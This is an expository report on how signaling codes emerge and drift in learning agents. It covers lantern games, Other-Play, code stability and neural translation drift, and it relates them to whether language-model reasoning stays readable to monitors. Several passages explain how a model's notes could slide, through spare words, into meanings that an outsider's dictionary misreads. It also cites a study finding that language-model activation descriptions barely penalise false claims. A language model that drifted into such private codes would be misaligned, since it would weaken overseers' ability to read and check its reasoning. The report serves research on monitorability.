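Networks trained on photographs can learn codes that have little to do with the objects shown. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, used pictures of 463 kinds of thing, such as beavers and bayonets. The sender and receiver were both given a pair of pictures showing different kinds. The sender was also given the target's position in the pair and sent one of 100 symbols, which the receiver had to use to pick the target. In a harder version, the receiver was given different pictures of the same two kinds, which should have encouraged a code for kinds. The networks learned that version in only 19 of 100 runs.

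Bouchacourt and Baroni then tested the best run of each version on pairs of random noise. The networks succeeded 95% of the time after the easier training and 87% after the harder training, compared with 50% by chance.

The symbols seem to have described a relation between the two pictures. When the experimenters kept the same pair of noise images but switched which one was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. A code like this does not sort single images into fixed groups. In the number game, a sender that saw both candidates could send *a* if the target was the larger one and *b* if it was the smaller. The receiver would go wrong only when the candidates were equal, and success would rise from 75% to 87.5%. A target of 10 would get message *a* beside 1 and message *b* beside 11, so nobody could write a dictionary that translates messages into numbers.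 The code would also work for 7 and 400, even if neither player had seen those numbers before. A code that compares some visual quality could work on noise images in the same way.

Ben Zion and colleagues say their theory supports the noise result, but the theory fits that result only loosely. Their sender sees only the target, and showing that arbitrary groupings are permitted doesn't explain why a code would still work on images unlike any in training.

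Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, ran a closer test. Their sender saw only the target, and the receiver had to find it among 128 photographs, so chance was 0.8%. When the sender and receiver saw the same photograph in training, they could later communicate about images of noise, succeeding 43% of the time if each had its own vision network and 85% if they shared one. When each saw its own randomly cropped, recolored and blurred copy in training, success on noise fell to chance (0.8%).

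A symbol that depends on the brightness of one corner doesn't help if the receiver's altered copy lacks that corner, so the code has to group images by features that survive the alterations. Dessì and colleagues found that symbols followed object categories more closely when the copies were altered, although success on new photographs dropped from over 90% to about 82%. The groups did not always match English words. Frequent symbols covered birds on branches, dogs indoors and things that glow in the dark.

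Mihai and Hare (2021) reached a similar result in *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*. They point out that networks can solve such games by hashing, or computing a compact fingerprint of the pixels. When they cropped, rotated and recolored the two players' images independently, networks with vision trained from scratch conveyed roughly as much information about objects as networks with pretrained vision. Adding noise to the sender's image mostly just made the game harder.

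### From details to categories

In *The Emergence of High-Level Semantics in a Signaling Game*, Bernard, Mickus and Takamura (2024) found that networks can develop categories with much less pressure to do so. Each computer-generated picture showed a large or small, red or blue cube or sphere at the top or bottom and on the left or right, which makes 32 categories. The sender saw one picture and sent a sequence of symbols, and the receiver chose between two pictures.

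Two scores were measured after training. The category score is the probability that the receiver prefers a new picture of the sender's category to one of another category, so chance is 0.5. For the abstractness score, the receiver chooses between the sender's own picture and another of the same category. This score is 1 if the receiver can't tell which one the sender saw and 0 if it always can.

| Receiver's target in training | Distractor in training | Category score | Abstractness |
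|---|---|---|---|
| Another picture of the sender's category | From another category | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The sender's own picture | From another category | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| The sender's own picture | Any picture | 0.77 | 0.51 |

The middle row surprised Bernard and colleagues, because details such as the background shade would have identified the picture just as well. Early in training, the networks quickly learned to identify pictures by such details, then gradually moved toward categories over 1,000 training epochs.

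The choice of distractor can favor categories, as in the number game. If the categories are {0, 1} and {10, 11}, the distractor could always come from the other category, or it could always be the other number in the same category.

| Numbers that share a message | Distractor from the other category | Distractor from the same category |
|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {10, 11} | 100% | 50% |
| {0, 10} and {1, 11} | 75% | 100% |
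| {0, 11} and {1, 10} | 75% | 100% |

The receiver has to discriminate in both columns, but the best partition in one is the worst in the other. Ben Zion and colleagues derive the same pattern for labeled data. Messages that each stay within one category work better when the distractors come from other categories, and messages that cut across categories work better when the distractors come from the target's category. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) therefore makes the similarity between target and distractors a setting of the game, with four levels.

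This can't fully explain why Bernard and colleagues found categories and Bouchacourt and Baroni did not, since both drew distractors from other categories. The rest of the difference is most likely due to what the sender sees. A code can compare two pictures only if the sender sees both, and in Bernard and colleagues' experiment the sender saw only one. Their world was also much simpler, with 32 regular categories instead of 463 kinds of photographed object. None of these experiments changed only what the sender sees, so that explanation remains a conjecture.

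Bernard and colleagues also tried to get categories without using category information in training. They added a third network that used the sender's message to forge a picture, and trained the receiver to reject the forgery. Details like background shade are easy to forge, so this training should make the sender rely on them less. Abstractness rose modestly, from 0.51 to 0.59, but the category score didn't change.

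### Equally good codes are not equally likely

When several codes have the same payoff, the way the receiver learns can still favor some of them. Rita and colleagues showed this by splitting the training loss for their game into two parts:

loss = H(X | M) + E[KL(best receiver ‖ actual receiver)].

The information loss, H(X | M), is the uncertainty about the input X that remains once the receiver has the message M. The co-adaptation loss is the average gap between the receiver's guesses and the best possible guesses for that sender's code. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions.

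If the receiver were always perfect, a code's score would depend only on how much information it lost, so all codes that left the same uncertainty would score equally. While the receiver is still learning, the sender also does better with a code that the receiver can already interpret. This favors learnable codes during training, an effect that doesn't appear in the final payoff.

Rita and colleagues tested this with a million possible objects, each with six attributes that could take ten values, and trained the networks on 4,000 of them. When sender and receiver learned together in the usual way, the messages soon became unambiguous, even for new objects. But the receiver overfitted: it learned to interpret the messages for the training objects and failed on others. In another setup, they restarted the receiver after every change to the sender and stopped its training before it overfitted.

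A fresh receiver trained on the code from the usual arrangement was 58% accurate on the attributes of new objects, compared with 95% for one trained on the code from the other arrangement. The second code was also more regular, with a correlation of 0.39 between distances among objects and distances among messages, compared with 0.22 for the first. The objects, the alphabet and the payoff were the same in both arrangements, so a monitor who knew only those could not have predicted which kind of code would result.

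### What reconstruction can leave out

If near misses earn credit, the code may fail to mark differences that barely affect the score. The best reconstruction code for the four numbers, for example, never separates 0 from 1.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports a comparable gap in a tool for monitoring language models. In a natural language autoencoder, one model writes an English description of another model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers. A partner model then tries to recover the numbers from the description, and training rewards close recovery.

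Denamganaï tested which of several descriptions led the partner closest to the real numbers. The right description beat descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat copies of itself with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points, chance 50%). Private wording doesn't seem to explain the lower rate, because paraphrases by another model barely affected the recovered numbers.

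The false-claim test used one released system and a sample of 35, and it assumes the original descriptions are true. Still, the result is what we would expect if a single claim has little effect on the recovered numbers, because training then does little to make the writer get that claim right. Denamganaï proposes adding a discrimination task in which the rivals are closely matched false descriptions. This resembles the number game in which the distractor is always the other number in the same category. That game rewards a code for separating 0 from 1, but with only two messages, such a code can't also tell small numbers from large ones.

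## What can tie signals to meanings an outsider already knows?

Partial credit can determine which states share a signal, but not which signal each group of states gets. To read the signals, an outsider needs something besides the task's reward that connects those signals to familiar meanings.

### Why renamed codes are equally likely

Swapping "one lantern" and "two lanterns" throughout any history of urn draws that ends in "one if by land, two if by sea" gives a history that ends in the opposite code. Both histories have the same probability, because the urns start out even, neither signal carries a penalty, and the learning rule doesn't depend on what is written on the balls. Since every history that leads to one code can be paired in this way with one that leads to the other, the two codes are equally likely.

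The same argument covers any learning rule and any number of signals. If a renaming π of the signals leaves the payoffs, signal costs, starting point and learning rule unchanged, then P(code) = P(π(code)). With four states and four signals, all 24 perfect codes are equally likely. An outsider who knows the task completely and picks one of the n! perfect codes as a translation will get one of the n signals right on average, a success rate of 1/n. Guessing the state without looking at the signals would do just as well.

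A neural network's random starting weights usually favor some signals over others, so a single run isn't symmetric. But if the method for choosing those weights treats all signals alike, the symmetry holds across runs. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of robots that learn in pairs to avoid collisions by swerving. Some pairs learn to swerve left and others right, so robots from separate training runs crash half the time when they meet.

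Agreement within a large group doesn't solve the outsider's problem either, because chance can determine which convention the group shares. *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication* (Blythe and Fisch, 2025) describes a model in which a signal that happens to have the strongest early link to a meaning can spread through a whole population, even if nobody ever finds out whether a message was understood.

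An anchor therefore has to break the symmetry in a way the outsider knows. The fixed order of signals in Shearer's learning rule breaks the symmetry slightly, but that doesn't help an outsider who doesn't know the order.

### Signals that stand out

People can often coordinate without talking because one option is more prominent than the rest. The economist Thomas Schelling asked where two friends who had lost each other in New York would go to meet. Lewis used the same idea, salience, to explain how people might settle on a first convention, whereas Skyrms showed that learning could produce one without salience. LaCroix's *On Salience and Signaling in Sender-Receiver Games* (2018) connects the two accounts by giving the game a parameter that sets the degree of salience.

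In the urn game, we can represent salience with extra starting balls. Suppose one lantern naturally suggests land and two suggest sea, and each player starts with one extra ball for each of those pairings. The next success is four times as likely to fit "one if by land" as the reverse code, just as it was after two lucky successes in the earlier example.

Salience has to link a particular signal to a particular state, not just make the signal conspicuous. If two lanterns are merely conspicuous, both of the sexton's urns might start with an extra "two lanterns" ball. Swapping land and sea throughout would then leave the game unchanged, so the two perfect codes would still be equally likely.

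Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) point out in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* that focal points usually rest on features that mean something to the players because of a shared background. Two New Yorkers have such a background, but a network trained from scratch shares little background with a person. The networks that Bouchacourt and Baroni trained on photographs, for example, relied on visual qualities that also worked when the images were random noise.

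### A preference for honesty

If players already share a language, a slight dislike of lying might be enough to keep them using its words with their usual meanings. *Language, meaning and games* (Demichelis and Weibull, 2008) studies the weakest version of this preference, in which players avoid lying only when honesty would not lower their payoff.

In the main example, two players exchange messages and then each choose action c or d. They get 9 each if both choose c and 7 each if both choose d. If they choose differently, the one who chose c gets 0 and the other gets 8. The language has a message for promising c, one for promising d, and one for promising nothing.

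Demichelis and Weibull proved that, in coordination games of this kind with a unique best equilibrium, only the best outcome is evolutionarily stable. Because players slightly prefer honesty, every equilibrium leaves at least one message unsent. In a population where everyone plays d, responses to that message can drift because nobody sends it. Once those responses no longer hurt the sender, a few newcomers can use the message as a secret handshake. They play c with each other and d with everyone else, and so earn more than the rest.

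The theorem guarantees good play, but the players can still lie about what they will do. Both can say "d" and play c, as long as each would respond to any other message by playing d. A player who honestly said "c" would then get at most 7 instead of 9. Demichelis and Weibull compare this to two friends who say they will meet at the bad restaurant when both know they are going to the good one, so an outsider who relied on the usual meanings of their words would predict the wrong restaurant.

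Even the result about good play depends on the preference being infinitely weak. Heller (2014), in a comment on *Language, Meaning, and Games*, gave players a small but finite dislike of lying, which they weigh against their payoff. In Heller's example, players get 3, 2 or 1 points for matching on one of three actions. A stable population can send four messages about equally often, play the 1-point action when the messages match and the 2-point action when they differ, and average about 1.75 points. Players say they will play the 3-point action about a quarter of the time, but never play it. Heller also showed that an infinitely weak dislike of *pronouncing* one message would produce the same theorem as an infinitely weak dislike of lying, so the theorem depends little on what the messages mean.

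These messages are promises about actions, but reports about states have the same weakness. Suppose everyone knows that one lantern means land, and the sexton loses a small amount ε for using the wrong number. The reversed code now yields 1 − ε instead of 1, so it is worse than the honest code. But if the players already use the reversed code and only the sexton switches to honest signals, Revere prepares the wrong defense and the payoff falls to 0. The reversed code therefore remains an equilibrium as long as ε is below 1.

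### Cheap signals for common states

Signals that differ in cost can fix the labeling if the states also differ in frequency. Suppose each lantern burns one unit of oil.

| Code | Oil per night, routes equally likely | Oil per night, nine attacks in ten by sea |
|---|---|---|
| One if by land, two if by sea | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Two if by land, one if by sea | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The second code is cheaper when the sea route is more common. An outsider who knows the price of oil and which route the British usually take can work this out without seeing the lanterns.

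*Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (Bullard, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) uses this principle to let independently trained partners understand each other. A robot moves across a grid, and a camera has to infer the intended meaning from the robot's final position. Longer moves use more energy, and some meanings are much more common than others. The best code therefore assigns the shortest moves to the most common meanings.

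Moves of equal length remain interchangeable, and partners who train together assign meanings to them arbitrarily. Bullard and colleagues' algorithm trains several pairs, looks for renamings that turn one pair's code into another's, and trains new pairs to succeed despite those renamings. The renamings preserve only the length of a move, so a stranger can tell apart at most as many meanings as there are different lengths.

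The code that uses the least energy may also be hard to reach. A pair that has settled on a code that uses more energy can't improve it by changing one side alone, and very unequal frequencies make pooling more likely, as happened with Barrett's urns. *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (2020) reports an earlier experiment in which some actions used equal energy, and adding an energy penalty made communication with unfamiliar partners only slightly more successful.

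### Drawings that look like things

Anyone who knows what snakes look like can understand a drawing of a snake. In *Visual Theory of Mind Enables the Invention of Proto-Writing*, Spiegel, Gelfond and Konidaris tested how far resemblance can tie signals to meanings. In their Signification Game, agents first learn on their own to respond correctly to images of the world. Later they also see one another's drawings, which they must interpret with the same network.

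In the first set of simulations, five agents learned to recognize handwritten digits and could draw two curves at a time. To measure resemblance, Spiegel and colleagues trained a separate network on real digits and checked how confidently it classified the drawings.

The results depended on the agents' interests. When senders were rewarded for tricking receivers into acting, and receivers were penalized for being tricked, the drawings became convincing copies of digits. When the agents cooperated, the drawings looked vaguely like digits at first but soon turned into abstract symbols. Even convincing digits became abstract when the agents began cooperating after 300 epochs (rounds of training) of trickery.

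Spiegel and colleagues attribute the change to what the agents saw. In the cooperative simulations, drawings gradually replaced images of the world, so receivers had less need to interpret drawings and real digits consistently. The symbols' shapes drifted, but the symbols still worked. A deceiver, by contrast, must keep producing drawings that look like real digits because its victims are still trying to tell digits from fakes.

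The second set used ten agents, three curves per drawing and photographs from ten categories, including snakes, bicycles and palm trees. Three curves can't look much like a photograph of a palm tree, and agents that reacted to drawings as if they were photographs struggled for hundreds of epochs. Other agents could reason about which category a drawing resembled *most*, given what else the sender might have drawn. Senders used their own vision to choose drawings that suggested the target more than the other categories, and receivers corrected for some things being harder to draw. These agents could communicate about half of the categories almost immediately and had high success rates after 300 epochs. Their drawings also became more abstract over time, although half of what the receivers saw still came from the world.

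Resemblance between signals and their meanings helped the agents get started, but cooperation alone did not preserve it. Resemblance is also possible only when the meaning has an appearance, which many steps in a calculation lack.

### Being understood by strangers

Players who might have to work with a stranger can't rely on habits they developed with one partner. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Crawford and Haller, 1990) studies two players who repeatedly try to choose the same action but have no common labels for the actions. Agreeing to choose "the first action" wouldn't help them, because neither knows which action the other would call first.

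Two players can still use their shared history to coordinate. Suppose each presses one of three buttons at random. If they match, they keep pressing that button. If they don't, both can press the remaining button on the next round, because the first round lets both identify it as the one neither has pressed.

With two buttons, a mismatch leaves no such button, so the players have to keep choosing at random until they match. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, note that even after a match, the players could either repeat the successful choice or alternate between the buttons. Either plan works perfectly if both players follow it, but they need another convention to choose between the plans. The same difficulty arises with four buttons and with six or more. Goyal and Janssen add that "do the same again" works only if both players agree about what counts as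 the same.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues turned the idea of play without labels into a training method. In their example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the other pays 0.9. Partners who train together learn to pull the same one of the nine, but strangers who each pull one of the nine match only one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. The lever that pays 0.9 is better for strangers because it is the only one they can both identify.

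Their method, Other-Play, trains each agent with a partner whose world has been randomly relabeled. Formally, it looks for the pair of policies π¹ and π² that maximizes

E[J(π¹, φ(π²))],

where J is the expected reward and φ is a random relabeling that leaves the game itself unchanged. A policy that depends on an arbitrary label will often fail under φ, so training favors policies that don't.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues tested this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give hints about color and rank. The rules treat all colors alike, so the method shuffled them. A perfect score is 25.

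| Training | With its training partner | With partners from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Ordinary, plus predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play, plus the same prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The first row shows the symmetry argument in practice. Agents communicate nearly perfectly within a pair and barely at all between pairs. When two agents from different runs were put together, one used a color hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

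Other-Play agents also played better with people. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with an ordinary one. But some private conventions remained. One agent used a hint about *any* color to mean "play your fifth card", which still works when the colors are shuffled. Treutlein and colleagues proved that Other-Play can have several best solutions that don't work together, so separately trained agents may still need an arbitrary way to choose among them.

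In the lantern game, Other-Play can't do better than chance. The relabeling swaps one lantern and two half the time, so even a perfect code succeeds only half the time. In Hanabi, players have common ground because the rules guarantee that a hint about blue identifies the blue cards. Expecting to meet strangers encourages players to use common ground if it exists, but can't create it where every signal is interchangeable.

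### What remains when a system talks only to itself

A system that writes only for its own later steps doesn't need a code that others could follow. Replacing the reader during training would restore some of that need, but familiar labels would give no advantage to a new reader that knows no language. When Rita and colleagues repeatedly restarted the receiver, they got a more regular code, but its symbols still had no meaning in any human language.

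There is also no preference for honesty unless someone adds one to the reward. If longer notes take more time or incur a penalty, training will still tend to favor short signals for common messages, but knowing that a signal is short and common helps a translator very little.

The closer counterpart to resemblance in language models is that a model reads its own chain of thought with the same weights it uses to read a person's question, much as the agents in the Signification Game read drawings and photographs with one network. Changing how the model reads a word everywhere would hurt its performance as long as it must understand ordinary English in the question. However, the model can often tell its own notes from the question, and in a long chain of thought, most of what it reads is its own. Under similar conditions, cooperative agents' drawings stopped resembling what they depicted, although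 drawings are a loose analogy for words.

The strongest remaining tie between signals and known meanings is the starting point. Training on human text is like adding thousands of balls for "one if by land" to the urns before the first night. It breaks the symmetry in favor of a code outsiders know, making that code by far the most likely starting point. But it adds nothing to the payoff for keeping that code.

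Suppose the sexton could also hang three lanterns as a spare signal, and Revere would take three to mean land. They could then reverse the original code one small change at a time.

| | Signal for land | Signal for sea | How Revere reads one, two and three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | One | Two | Land, sea, land |
| Land moves to three; Revere rereads the unused one | Three | Two | Sea, sea, land |
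| Sea moves to one; Revere rereads the unused two | Three | One | Sea, land, land |
| Land moves to two | Two | One | Sea, land, land |

Revere prepares the right defense at every stage, so the reward never falls and the players have no incentive to return to the original meanings. An outsider who still uses the original dictionary is now wrong every time. Language models have many spare words and phrasings, so a reward for correct answers alone wouldn't rule out the same kind of change. Experiments are needed to show whether training actually produces it. To reward the familiar meanings continually, training would have to score the text itself, for example by how well a reader who knows only ordinary English could act on it.

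## How stable is a code once both sides have learned it?

The sexton and Revere could reverse their code without a single failed defense if they could also use three lanterns as a signal. If their only signals were one lantern and two, they couldn't begin the reversal without a failure, because any change by one player alone would make the defense wrong for at least one route.

### Three grades of stability

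When a code is in equilibrium, a change to one player's rule is *free* if it doesn't lower the payoff while the other player's rule stays the same. In a strict equilibrium, neither player can make a free change.

The other two grades cover newcomers who can freely change both the sending and reading rules. A code is evolutionarily stable if such newcomers always succeed less often with each other than the established players do, so they are driven out. It is neutrally stable if they never succeed more often, so they gain no advantage but are not necessarily driven out.

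If every player both sends and receives, a code is evolutionarily stable exactly when it is strict. If a change in sending didn't affect payoffs, newcomers could adopt it and keep the same reading rule. They would then do exactly as well with each other as everyone else does with them, which evolutionary stability rules out.

The economist Karl Wärneryd applied these definitions to Lewis's game in 1993. Pawlowitsch (2006) describes Wärneryd's result and its limits in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal proto-language*. When there are as many signals as states, only perfect codes are evolutionarily stable. They are also the only neutrally stable codes if every player follows the same pure (non-random) rules.

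In Skyrms's three-state pooling code, one signal is idle and one state always fails. Newcomers can send the idle signal in that state and respond to it with the right act. They do no worse with the established players than those players do with each other, and newcomers paired together succeed in every state.

But players in a population can follow different rules, which makes the population's average behavior mixed. Pawlowitsch worked out which codes are neutrally stable in that case, assuming equally likely states and equally costly signals. An equilibrium code has to meet two conditions:

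1. If a signal is idle, the receiver must choose every act at least some of the time.
2. States that share a signal can't use any other signal, and signals that share a meaning can't have any other meaning.

| Code | Success | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Three states with one signal each, no spare | 100% | Strict |
| Two states with one signal each, one spare | 100% | Neutral |
| A uses signals 1 and 2; B and C share 3; the receiver guesses between B and C | 67% | Neutral |
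| A uses signal 1; B and C share 3; 2 is idle; the receiver always guesses B | 67% | Unstable |
| A and B both use signals 1 and 2; C uses 3 | 67% | Unstable |

The third row is the code that Barrett's urn players got stuck in. Neutral stability is weak, however. Huttegger and colleagues report that when a few members of a population adopt new rules at random, the three-state game has at least one resting point near a partial pooling code, but it is unstable.

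### A ring of perfect codes

A perfect code with a spare signal is neutrally stable because no new strategy can beat a perfect score. This guarantees that the score stays perfect, but the signal used for each meaning can still change.

With two routes and three possible signals, there are twelve perfect codes. The sexton has six ways to pick different signals for land and sea, and Revere has two ways to read the unused signal. From each code, exactly two single changes lead to another perfect code: Revere can reread the unused signal, or the sexton can switch between the two signals that Revere reads alike. These changes connect all twelve codes in a single ring. The reversal of the lantern code took five steps along it.

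If the players make free changes at random, with both directions around the ring equally likely, they will need 30 changes on average to reach the reversed code. In the long run, they will spend equal time on each of the twelve. The table shows how an outsider would fare with the original dictionary, in which one lantern means land, two mean sea, and three have no entry.

| Signals for land and sea | Outsider's reading on land nights | Outsider's reading on sea nights |
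|---|---|---|
| One, two | Right | Right |
| Three, two | None | Right |
| Three, one | None | Wrong |
| Two, one | Wrong | Wrong |
| Two, three | Wrong | None |
| One, three | Right | None |

In the long run, the outsider's dictionary gives a right answer a third of the time, a wrong answer a third of the time, and no answer the rest of the time, so half of the answers it gives are wrong.

One spare signal is enough to relabel any number of states, because the players can build any relabeling from swaps of two signals, and each swap needs only one spare. More spares allow more free changes at every step. A vocabulary rich in synonyms therefore makes the meanings easier to change after learning, though Barrett found that it also makes learning less likely to get stuck.

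### Do players take the free path?

Whether players move around the ring depends on how they learn. Urn players would tend to stay where they are, because Revere adds balls only to the urn for a signal he has seen, so his reading of an idle signal never changes. Moving around the ring requires some source of random variation.

*Dynamics in atomic signaling games* (2013) studies a community whose members occasionally revise their codes, usually by copying the most successful member but sometimes by switching to a random variant. If random switches are rare enough, the members agree on a single perfect code nearly all the time, but that code changes, and the community eventually uses every perfect code. When there is a spare signal, a member who interprets it differently does exactly as well as everyone else, so the new interpretation can spread by chance.

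Something similar may have happened in human languages. *Neutral stability, drift, and the diversification of languages* (Pawlowitsch, Mertikopoulos and Ritt, 2011) gives the example of English "clean" and German "klein", which have a common origin, but "klein" means "small". In the paper's model, a population can use a signal for more than one concept, and chance changes the mix of equally successful variants. Different mixes then allow different meanings to take over, even though everyone is cooperating. The model shows that a word's meaning can split this way, but not that this is what happened with "clean" and "klein".

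The same kind of drift can move players out of a bad code. In Barrett's trap, the sender can stop using signal 2 for state A without reducing success, since signal 1 works equally well. The receiver can then start reading signal 2 as C, again without reducing success. The sender then does better by using signal 2 for C. Barrett's players with randomly disturbed urns all approached perfect codes, and they may have done so in a similar way. If so, the random variation that helped them succeed also made their labels harder to predict.

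### What blocks the path

When each lantern burns a unit of oil and the routes are equally likely, the original code and its reverse use the same amount of oil. But every way around the ring from one to the other passes through a code that uses 2.5 units a night instead of 1.5. The first move toward the signal that burns more oil now uses extra oil, so the players stay where they are. Jäger (2008), in *Evolutionary stability conditions for signaling games with costly signals*, proves a general version for games in which every signal has a different cost and every state has a different probability. When there are more signals than states, no single code is evolutionarily stable, because the receiver can still change how it interprets the unused signals. But there are stable *sets* of codes, and in these the sender never uses the most costly signals.

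Signal costs can also keep a bad code stable. In one of Jäger's examples, the sender uses the same free signal for two states, one occurring 75% of the time and the other 25%. A second signal costs 0.1. The receiver always acts as if the common state holds. In the rare state, the sender would gain from the second signal only if the receiver had more than a 10% chance of reading it correctly. Small changes in how the receiver reads that signal therefore give the sender no reason to use it, and the players keep earning 0.75 when they could earn 0.975. The example shows that this kind of ambiguity can survive unequal state probabilities and signal costs, which Pawlowitsch had expected to remove it.

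Transmission errors make it matter how the receiver reads strings that the sender never chooses. Suppose the sender uses 000 for land and 111 for sea, and each digit has a one-in-ten chance of flipping. The receiver does best to go with the majority of digits, and is right 97.2% of the time. Errors sometimes produce the other six strings. If the receiver started reading 001 as sea, it would misread many land messages with one flipped digit. If the sender alone switched from 000 to 001 for land, the receiver would read only 82.8% of land messages correctly. Neither player can change its part of the code alone without causing more errors, even though the sender leaves six strings unused.

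*Nash Codes for Noisy Channels* (Hernández and von Stengel, 2012) proves that every binary code is an equilibrium if errors affect each digit independently and the receiver decodes as well as possible, breaking ties consistently. This includes poor codes. For example, four equally likely states can be encoded as 000, 100, 010 and 001. At a one-in-ten error rate per digit, replacing 100 with 110 would raise the success rate from 79.2% to 81.0%, but the sender has no reason to make that change until the receiver changes too.

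The result fails for channels with three symbols. In Hernández and von Stengel's counterexample, the receiver reads symbol 0 as one state and symbols 1 and 2 as the other. The sender uses symbol 1 for the second state, which the receiver then identifies correctly 90% of the time. But symbol 2 never arrives as 0, so the sender can succeed every time by switching to it. Noise doesn't make every code stable, and when it does, that stability is little evidence of the code's quality.

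**Continued use.** A sender's own slips can have a similar effect. Suppose the sexton now signals land with three lanterns but still hangs one on 1% of land nights. If Revere started reading one lantern as sea, he would get those nights wrong. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may occasionally use a word in its old sense, which would discourage a new reading of that word. When every signal is regularly used for its own meaning, none can take on a new meaning without causing errors.

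Suppose a second rider also watches the tower, knows only the original dictionary, and contributes to the payoff. Moving land to three lanterns would now leave him without a message, so the code could no longer change this way, however small his contribution. If the second rider instead learns along with Revere, the code can still change, but more slowly, because the sexton has to wait until both riders happen to read a spare signal the same way before he can use it.

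### One deviant and one joint update

In a community, a perfect code with no spare signals is hard to replace. If nine people out of ten use the original lantern code and one uses the reverse, the deviant fails with all nine others, while each of them succeeds with eight of their nine partners, so people who copy success will not copy the deviant. The reversed code does better only when more than half the community uses it. The same threshold applies to any two perfect codes. If the codes differ on only a few states, a deviant loses less but still does worse than the majority.

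A system that writes to itself is not constrained by other people's habits. If one update flips both its writing rule and its reading rule, nothing is lost, even when the code is a strict equilibrium, because strictness only guarantees a loss when one rule changes without the other.

Training usually makes small changes, though, and a gradual swap would be costly. Let p be the probability that the sexton sends by the original code, and also the probability that Revere reads by it, with the two choices independent. The chance of success is

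p² + (1 − p)².

The success rate is 100% when p is 1, 82% when p is 0.9, and 50% when p is 0.5. Training that rewards success would resist the first small step away from the current code, even though switching completely to the other code would work just as well.

Changing the code through a spare signal causes no such drop in success. While Revere reads both one and three lanterns as land, the sexton can divide land nights between them in any proportion and still succeed every time. Once the sexton stops using one lantern for land, Revere can change his reading of that signal as gradually as he likes. Gradual training is therefore more likely to change a code through synonyms than by swapping two words directly.

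A community's code can be stable even if some members send a signal for one state but read it as another, as in one of Pawlowitsch's examples of a neutrally stable population. Those members can still communicate because they talk to other people. A system with the same mismatch would misread its own notes.

### Old partners and new ones

*From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments with repeated reference games, in which one person describes the same unfamiliar figures over several rounds so that a partner can pick them out. A speaker might begin with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and, after three to six repetitions, say only "martini". Partners still understand, but people who overhear only the later rounds often don't.

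Changing partners partly undoes the shortening of descriptions. In a 1992 experiment, Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs and Herbert Clark replaced the listener after six rounds. Speakers went back to long descriptions, then shortened them again with the new partner. Mistakes remained rare throughout, at about 2.3%, so the speakers had evidently adjusted to what each listener knew.

Hawkins and colleagues explain this with a model called CHAI, short for Continual Hierarchical Adaptation through Inference. In the model, each person has beliefs about what words mean to a particular partner and more general beliefs about what they mean in the community. Success with one partner quickly changes the beliefs about that partner, while the general beliefs change more slowly, as similar experiences with several partners add up.

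The model's speaker weighs being understood against the effort of speaking. The value of saying u to pick out object o is

U(u; o) = (1 − w) · log L(o | u) − w · c(u),

where L is the probability that the listener picks o, c is the cost of the words, and w is the weight given to cost. Suppose each word costs 1, w is 0.1, and the partner would understand the eight-word martini description 95% of the time. "Martini" alone then becomes the better choice once the partner has more than about a 44% chance of understanding it. With a stranger the chance may be much lower, so the long description returns.

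Conventions can still spread beyond a pair. In a 2010 study by Nicolas Fay and colleagues, people in groups of eight communicated through drawings, pairing with each of the other members in turn. After the first few changes of partner, they started over, as Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's speakers had. With later partners, their first drawings moved closer to the ones they had already settled on. The study had only four groups, so it is weak evidence for how fast this happens.

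A system that writes only to itself never gets a new listener who would make it return to long descriptions. People's notes to themselves are a closer comparison than their conversations, and Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that pairs' final labels are at least as short as such notes. A shortened label isn't necessarily arbitrary. "Martini" still comes from the original description, and someone who heard the first round could probably follow it, but an overhearer who joins late has only the final label.

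## Does a model that starts with human language keep it when trained only for success?

Rewarding a model only for success does not limit how far its use of words can drift from the meanings it learned from human text. In early experiments, small networks soon began misusing English words. Current language models tend to stay closer to their starting language, but they can still drift.

### Translating through English

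Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, turned translation into a signaling game. One network translated a French sentence into English, and another translated that English into German. Each had first learned its own task from human translations. The researchers then trained them together on photo captions. The first network received a higher reward when the second gave a higher probability to the correct German sentence, so the reward didn't depend on whether the English was good.

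The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation's. The fluency reward came from a language model trained on Wikipedia articles.

| Training | English message | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second network learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn, with a reward for the German alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
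| The same, plus a reward for fluent English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| The same, plus rewards for fluency and for matching the photo | 23.65 | 27.87 |

The English got much worse as the German improved, but this drift was a side effect of the training and was not necessary for success. About three quarters of the improvement in German was achievable without changing the English at all, and the networks that stayed closest to English also produced the best German.

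In one run, the first network used "punk" to mean "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human English had "child". No training data linked the two words. The second network still produced the German word for "child", so the new labeling worked as well as the old one.

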